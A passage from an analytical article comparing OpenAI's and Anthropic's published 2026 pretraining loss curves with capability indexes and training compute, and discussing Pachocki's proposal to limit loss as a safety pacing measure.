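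That is reassuring but not conclusive. Ivanov's models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and a model a hundred times larger will predict nearly everything better. These size differences could produce a close match between code and web text even if one company had shifted its training data heavily towards code. The match was also looser for individual datasets, and OpenAI's test resembles a single dataset more than a mixture.

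Even if the objection is right, it affects how to interpret the drop more than whether it happened. A better data mixture is a legitimate way to improve pretraining, and programming is among the most valuable things these models do. But GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge of history or medicine may not have improved by the same amount.

A change of tokenizer may also distort the comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that packs more text into each token raises the loss even if the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for the switch.

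If the newer tokens hold more of this code on average, loss fell more during the flat years than it appears to have. For example, if they hold 3% more, GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 would be equivalent to 0.850 in GPT-4's tokens. Its improvement on GPT-4 would then be 0.06 instead of 0.034, which is almost exactly what the scaling law predicted.

The tokenizer switch can't explain the 2026 drop, because it happened two years earlier and would have pushed the loss up. Another tokenizer change could have lowered the loss from 0.876 to 0.761 only if the new tokens held 13% less text. OpenAI has instead moved to larger vocabularies, whose tokens hold more text, going from about 50,000 tokens to 100,000 and then 200,000.

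Ord also suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible. However, other evidence dates a change in OpenAI's pretraining to about the same time. Brockman called GPT-5.5 a new pretrain before OpenAI published any losses, and GPT-6 Astra's training data runs to the end of April 2026. Anthropic's loss, measured on different text, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear for Anthropic. An error in OpenAI's test could have exaggerated the drop but is unlikely to have created it.

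### No matching jump in ability

If better prediction makes models more capable, measures of ability should show a break when the loss does. According to Techkoll, METR looked for one in the ECI and in its own METR Capability Index and found none at that time. Epoch AI's scores also seem to show no break.

| OpenAI model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
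| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 174 |

OpenAI's best score rose by about 15 points a year from August to December 2025, and at the same rate from December to March 2026, despite the break in the loss. From March to November 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year. The increase in rate may be real, but individual scores can be off by 2 or 3 points, and the increase is far less than sevenfold.

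When one of several sources of progress speeds up, total progress speeds up by less. Most of the earlier rise in the ECI had not come from falling loss, so a sevenfold jump was never a sensible expectation. Still, it is puzzling that such a large change in the loss had so little visible effect on the total.

On December 5, 2026, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to think for longer. Using tokens better can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss. The balance between these two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models over time, and both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly. OpenAI could therefore have gained mostly from longer and better thinking up to 2025 and more from better base models in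 2026, while its total gains stayed fairly steady.

Techkoll notes that METR publishes such notes with less review than its full reports, and that they don't necessarily represent the organization's view. The idea fits the gains of o1 and o3, which depended heavily on long chains of thought. But it is only right if progress in using tokens slowed around the time pretraining sped up. That is plausible if scaling RL had come to require a lot of compute by then, as Ord's arithmetic suggested, or if OpenAI moved people and chips from RL to pretraining. It could also be a coincidence that will disappear with a few more months of scores.

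One way to test this explanation would be to give OpenAI's models the same small limit on output tokens. If the explanation is right, their scores should have risen slowly before 2026 and quickly afterwards, much as the loss fell. A delay is also possible, because new base models need new RL, and OpenAI may have released GPT-5.5 before learning to make full use of its base. In that case, the ECI should still be catching up, and its faster rise since March could be the start of that process.

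### Pachocki's case for prediction

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that companies agree to limit how far the loss may fall before their safety work catches up. The proposal depends on his argument that a model's intelligence comes from one process, training it to compress a very large body of text. He writes that modern AI looks from a distance like other software, with many techniques for many purposes, but in his view those techniques are mostly "*harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from this much simpler process.

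Compression and prediction are the same task. A token the model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. At GPT-4's loss, a million tokens of OpenAI's code would take about 164 kilobytes, and at GPT-6.2 Astra's loss about 137 kilobytes, not counting the model itself. To save those last kilobytes, a model has to predict the hard tokens well, which in a program often means working out what the code is supposed to do. On this view, learning to predict text teaches a model about programs, arguments and people, and RL then trains it to use what it has learned.

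OpenAI's models became far more capable in the years when their loss barely moved, which is the obvious objection to Pachocki's account. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Pachocki's account allows for this, because a company can use the same base model badly or well. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he also states that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so the measure was never meant to include what a model gains from reasoning.

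That defense makes the argument harder to refute but less useful for forecasting. If harnessing can add more than 20 points to a fixed base, someone who knows only the loss can't predict how capable the final model will be. Ivanov's results also suggest that loss alone is not enough. A linear formula using only the base model's loss and the release date accounts for 90% of the variation in ability among his 19 models, but it needs both inputs.

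Pachocki's claim is better supported if he means that better prediction raises what the other methods can achieve. DeepSeek found that RL worked much better on strong base models than on weak ones, and Shen and colleagues found the same in chess. Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, also regards loss as an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

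Pachocki also connects particular losses with particular abilities. According to overfeed.news's summary of his post, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. A loss in that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means that predicting the next token is, on average, about as uncertain as a coin toss. There is no mathematical reason for abilities to appear at that point, and the same model would have a different loss on another test text. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

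At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI would release a model that reaches 0.70 about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra, in the spring of 2027. At the slower pace of 2022 to 2025, it would take until the second half of 2029.

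## Anthropic's figures: loss, ability and compute compared

Anthropic answered Pachocki's proposal on December 4, 2026. Kaplan published the pretraining loss of the company's base models going back to Claude 1 (March 2023). He also compared both companies' losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal ability index, so his charts show how much a model's ability can rise while its loss stays the same.

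### Same loss, different ability

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, gives the values in Kaplan's charts. The last column of the table adds public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* as an outside check.

| Model | Release | Loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
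| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for an update that Anthropic also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

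AECI scores rose 10.5 points across the three Sonnet models in eight months, with no change in loss. From GPT-4o to o3, they rose 22 points in eleven months, while the loss fell by only 0.002. If the AECI works like the public index, a 22-point gain would raise a model's score from 20% to 95% on a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2. Epoch AI's scores use a different scale but rank the seven models in the same order.

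The losses are comparable only within each company. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 therefore doesn't mean that it predicted text three times as well as GPT-4o. For example, if tokens average four characters, a loss of 0.9 per token equals 0.225 per character. Percentage changes aren't comparable either, because some text has more unavoidable loss than other text.

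Comparisons of AECI scores between the two companies probably favor Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one. This matters less for comparing o3 with GPT-4o, since both are OpenAI models.

### How close this comes to isolating post-training

If two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must come from something that loss doesn't measure, and post-training is the obvious candidate. Ivanov applied the same reasoning to open models from many companies, but had to correct statistically for differences in their losses. Kaplan's comparisons need almost no correction, and each uses models from one company, measured on the same test text.

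Some of the models probably share a base model. A base model tested twice on the same text gets the same loss, so three identical losses of 0.279 suggest that Anthropic built all three Sonnets on one pretraining run. Epoch AI and Ord had to assume this when they divided Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains between training and longer answers. The matching figures of 0.904 likewise support the common view that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

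o3's 0.902 suggests a slightly different base, either GPT-4o with some further pretraining or another model of about the same quality. If it was GPT-4.1, as Epoch AI thinks likely, then GPT-4.1's base model was hardly any better than GPT-4o's at predicting OpenAI's code.

However, the reasoning models used far more test-time compute as well as different post-training. Epoch AI's scores are for o1 and o3 at high effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. The 22-point gain therefore combines the effects of RL and longer answers. Lorica credits much of the gain to RL, which is reasonable if RL's contribution includes teaching the model to use the extra tokens.

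Base models with equal loss on one kind of text can also differ in other ways. A company might add recent facts, images or very long documents to pretraining without changing how well the model predicts the test text. Post-training also includes more than RL on reasoning problems. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 2.9 points higher than its predecessor before Anthropic had released any reasoning model, presumably because of better fine-tuning and ordinary RL.

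GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher without long chains of thought. Better pretraining therefore improved ability, although OpenAI also had nine more months to improve post-training. But o3, despite its higher loss, scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for those two models don't overlap, so the difference isn't measurement error.

According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss gives something like a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. A strong base model is unlikely to become a very weak assistant, but how much it can improve depends on later training. The lower bound is loose because careless post-training can make a good base model worse.

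### Anthropic's loss in 2026

The full series has one flat stretch and then falls again.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 | 130–140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
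| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

(The article in 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released it on November 9.)

The same article describes the curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. Among released models, the decline hardly steepened. Their loss fell by 0.063 from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, or about 0.020 a year, and by 0.013 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, or 0.022 a year. The loss of the unreleased models fell faster, by 0.013 in three months. But there are only three of them, and a fair comparison would need the losses of models that Anthropic used internally in earlier years.

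Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss, by contrast, fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before. Anthropic never paused for as long as OpenAI did, and its loss fell more steadily. This supports the idea that much of OpenAI's drop came from catching up after a long pause.

If the loss of released models fell at nearly its old pace, better pretraining is unlikely to explain most of the faster rise in Anthropic's AECI scores that began in late 2025, unless each small fall in loss had become more valuable. Other possible explanations are nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic scaled up RL later than OpenAI did, and METR's view that AI assistance sped up the research.

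Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same loss, so they may share a base model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, estimates the model's score at about 161 from a chart that Anthropic published in April. Fable 5 scored 169.9 two months later. That would be a gain of about 9 points with no fall in loss, but the figure is uncertain because new benchmark results can shift the whole scale.

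### How much the lower loss was worth

Comparing each unreleased model with its released counterpart from the same month gives a rough estimate of how much lower loss now adds to ability. Because their dates match, the two had about the same time to benefit from better post-training.

| Month | Released model | How much lower the unreleased model's loss was | How much higher it scored |
|---|---|---|---|
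| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.010 | 1.2 points |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.012 | 4.4 points |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 0.012 | 6.9 points |

On average, each 0.01 reduction in loss went with a score about 3.7 points higher. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.013 and the score rose by 9.5 points. At the average rate, the lower loss would account for 4.8 of those points, or about half.

That matches Ivanov's split for open models, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Lower loss accounts for about a sixth of the gain using only the August pair, and almost four-fifths using only the November pair. The models in each pair may also differ in size and in how much of their post-training Anthropic had finished. Unfinished RL could explain the August model's small lead.

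Mowshowitz says that loss misses "at least half the picture" because it measures only pretraining. Half is a fair guess for Anthropic's recent models, but loss reflected almost none of the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3.

### Most runs were below 10²⁶ FLOP

The same day, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less. backslashN reports in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) a later clarification that this figure includes post-training and RL.

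This figure is surprisingly low. It is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and below even the lowest hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic was spending on compute each quarter by late 2026. All the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have completed the run in two and a half days.

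The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and perhaps Opus 5.5 did too. McCandlish's statement would then be about smaller models, such as Opus 4.6, which advanced the frontier in February. The exceptions matter because they include Anthropic's strongest models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier, larger than Opus, so its size may partly explain its low loss.

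Nesov nevertheless had to lower his estimates for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had guessed that Anthropic trained them on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, with 650 billion parameters in use for each token. He now suggests about 25,000 H100s and 450 billion parameters. These are guesses based on prices and hardware, and the large revision shows that outsiders know little about individual training runs.

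In March 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly what GPT-4 used and about a fifth of 10²⁶.

Under the 2020 scaling law, five times the compute would lower Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss from 0.279 to about 0.257. Every 2026 model in the table had a lower loss than that. If the law roughly holds for Anthropic's test text, each of these models was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with better methods, or with both.

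### Why Kaplan thinks methods outweigh larger runs

Kaplan's explanation is that better training methods have improved ability more than larger runs have. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his view that training compute is no longer enough to judge what a model can do. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, as long as its research keeps getting more productive.

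Both men say compute remains essential. Companies need it for experiments, for generating synthetic data and for RL. A method that reduces the compute needed for a final run may have taken hundreds of trial runs to find. So progress can depend on a company having far more chips than before, even if the final runs stay the same size.

Anthropic has some incentive to appear efficient, and McCandlish said he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their figures. But publishing the number helps those competitors. It also supports Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold for regulating a large developer's models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other companies. The statement is therefore fairly credible, but without a figure for each model, outsiders can't work out how much the methods improved.

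### Pretraining can improve without growing

Besides scale and RL, models can improve through better use of the same pretraining compute, which people in the field describe with a multiplier. If a new method reaches a given loss with a third of the compute, its multiplier is 3, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP matches an older run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Nesov guesses that Anthropic gained a multiplier of about 3 during 2026, and that Opus 5.5 was among the first models to benefit. Opus models are smaller than Fable models, yet Opus 5.5 had a lower loss than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released a month earlier. Better data or methods are the natural explanation, but Anthropic could also have trained the smaller model on much more text.

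He also thinks both companies continue pretraining existing base models between releases, and that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more pretraining. If so, the company uses more compute on pretraining without making the model larger or starting a new run. This is hard for customers to distinguish from progress in post-training, because they see only a new version number at a similar price.

If no company trains a larger model in a given year, that is therefore only weak evidence that pretraining has stopped improving. A fall in loss is also weak evidence of a larger training run.

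### Better data or better model design?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to find out where such multipliers come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They then trained models using combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, at several compute budgets.

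The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's and the latest was OLMo-2's. The two recipes differ in the network's internal functions, how it represents word order, and the algorithm that adjusts its parameters. The 2019 training text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb were drawn from the whole web, with a trained classifier picking pages likely to improve a model.

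They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and asked how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score. They couldn't compare loss on one fixed text because each model had trained on different data and would have done better on text that resembled its training data.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 |
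| Better model design and training recipe | 3.7 |
| Both, if the gains multiply | about 44 |

The multiplier from data was therefore about three times the multiplier from model design. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, and adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. A combined multiplier of 44 over six years works out at about 1.9 a year, so a developer could train an equally good model each year with about half the previous year's compute.

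However, the experiment was very small. Its largest compute budget was 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP and would take one H100 about seven hours. Patel and Han give several reasons why the split may differ for frontier models.

Poor text wastes a large part of a small model's limited capacity. A large model may have room for nearly everything and learn to ignore the poor parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger collection of lower average quality.

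Another reason model design may matter more at large scale is that many design changes made large runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Examples include mixture-of-experts models and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a central part of the network. Tests on tiny models don't measure this benefit, because those models would have trained successfully without the changes.

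The benchmarks may also favor the newer data. If a classifier selects pages because they improve test scores, models trained on those pages will tend to do better on multiple-choice tests. That is a real improvement for some purposes, but the scores may overstate how much better the text is in general.

Even with these limits, the result makes Kaplan's claim more plausible, because public research alone produced large savings in pretraining compute without RL or larger models. The result doesn't show that the savings will continue. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, and they point out that filtering a fixed supply of text can improve it only so much. If synthetic data can't extend the supply, their main source of gains will run out, and Sutskever's concern will apply again.

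They also report Ryan Greenblatt's argument that automated researchers could speed up this work. Comparing datasets mostly means training models on each and measuring the results, which AI agents could do in large numbers. McCandlish likewise expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

### What each side thinks drives progress

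Pachocki's proposed limit on loss follows from his view that a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining. According to 机器之心's summary of his case, loss is also a practical warning sign because it reflects many abilities at once and a company can measure it before starting RL. He acknowledges that loss misses advances outside pretraining, but he would be unlikely to propose it as a central measure if he thought those advances could replace better base models indefinitely.

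Kaplan gives RL a larger role. A loss limit set between GPT-4.5's 0.876 and o3's 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. He expects companies facing such a limit would train smaller base models with much heavier RL, and might even slip next-token prediction into the RL stage. That strategy would be pointless unless RL could replace much of pretraining.

He also argues that a company could make its loss look worse without harming the finished model, for example by changing how training updates shrink near the end of pretraining. This would do the company almost no harm, because customers pay for ability, not for low loss. If he is right, even the link between loss and what a model learned in pretraining depends partly on nobody having a reason to manipulate the loss.

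Anthropic still seems to consider pretraining important. It delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks with the stated aim of slowing the frontier, which would make little sense if the run didn't matter. Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least 15 times as much as most of the year's Claude models.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) go further than Kaplan. They say it is unclear to what extent further progress in post-training depends on better base models. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. That system could then probably help build still more capable ones despite a limit on pre-training perplexity.

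OpenAI's history gives this view some support, since its models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with little change in loss. But much of that improvement came when RL was a small part of training. An attempt to repeat it with today's base models would start with much more compute already going to RL, and the same-month comparisons suggest that lower loss still adds several points for Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues offer their view as a possibility, and neither company has published an experiment that tests it by freezing one of the 2026 base models and continuing to scale its RL.

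They still support a limit on loss, preferably with limits on research into pretraining methods. Without limits on research, researchers would keep finding improvements while the limit on loss was in force, and a company could use them all at once when it ended. Loss would then drop suddenly, much as gw thinks OpenAI's did in 2026 after two years of unused research.
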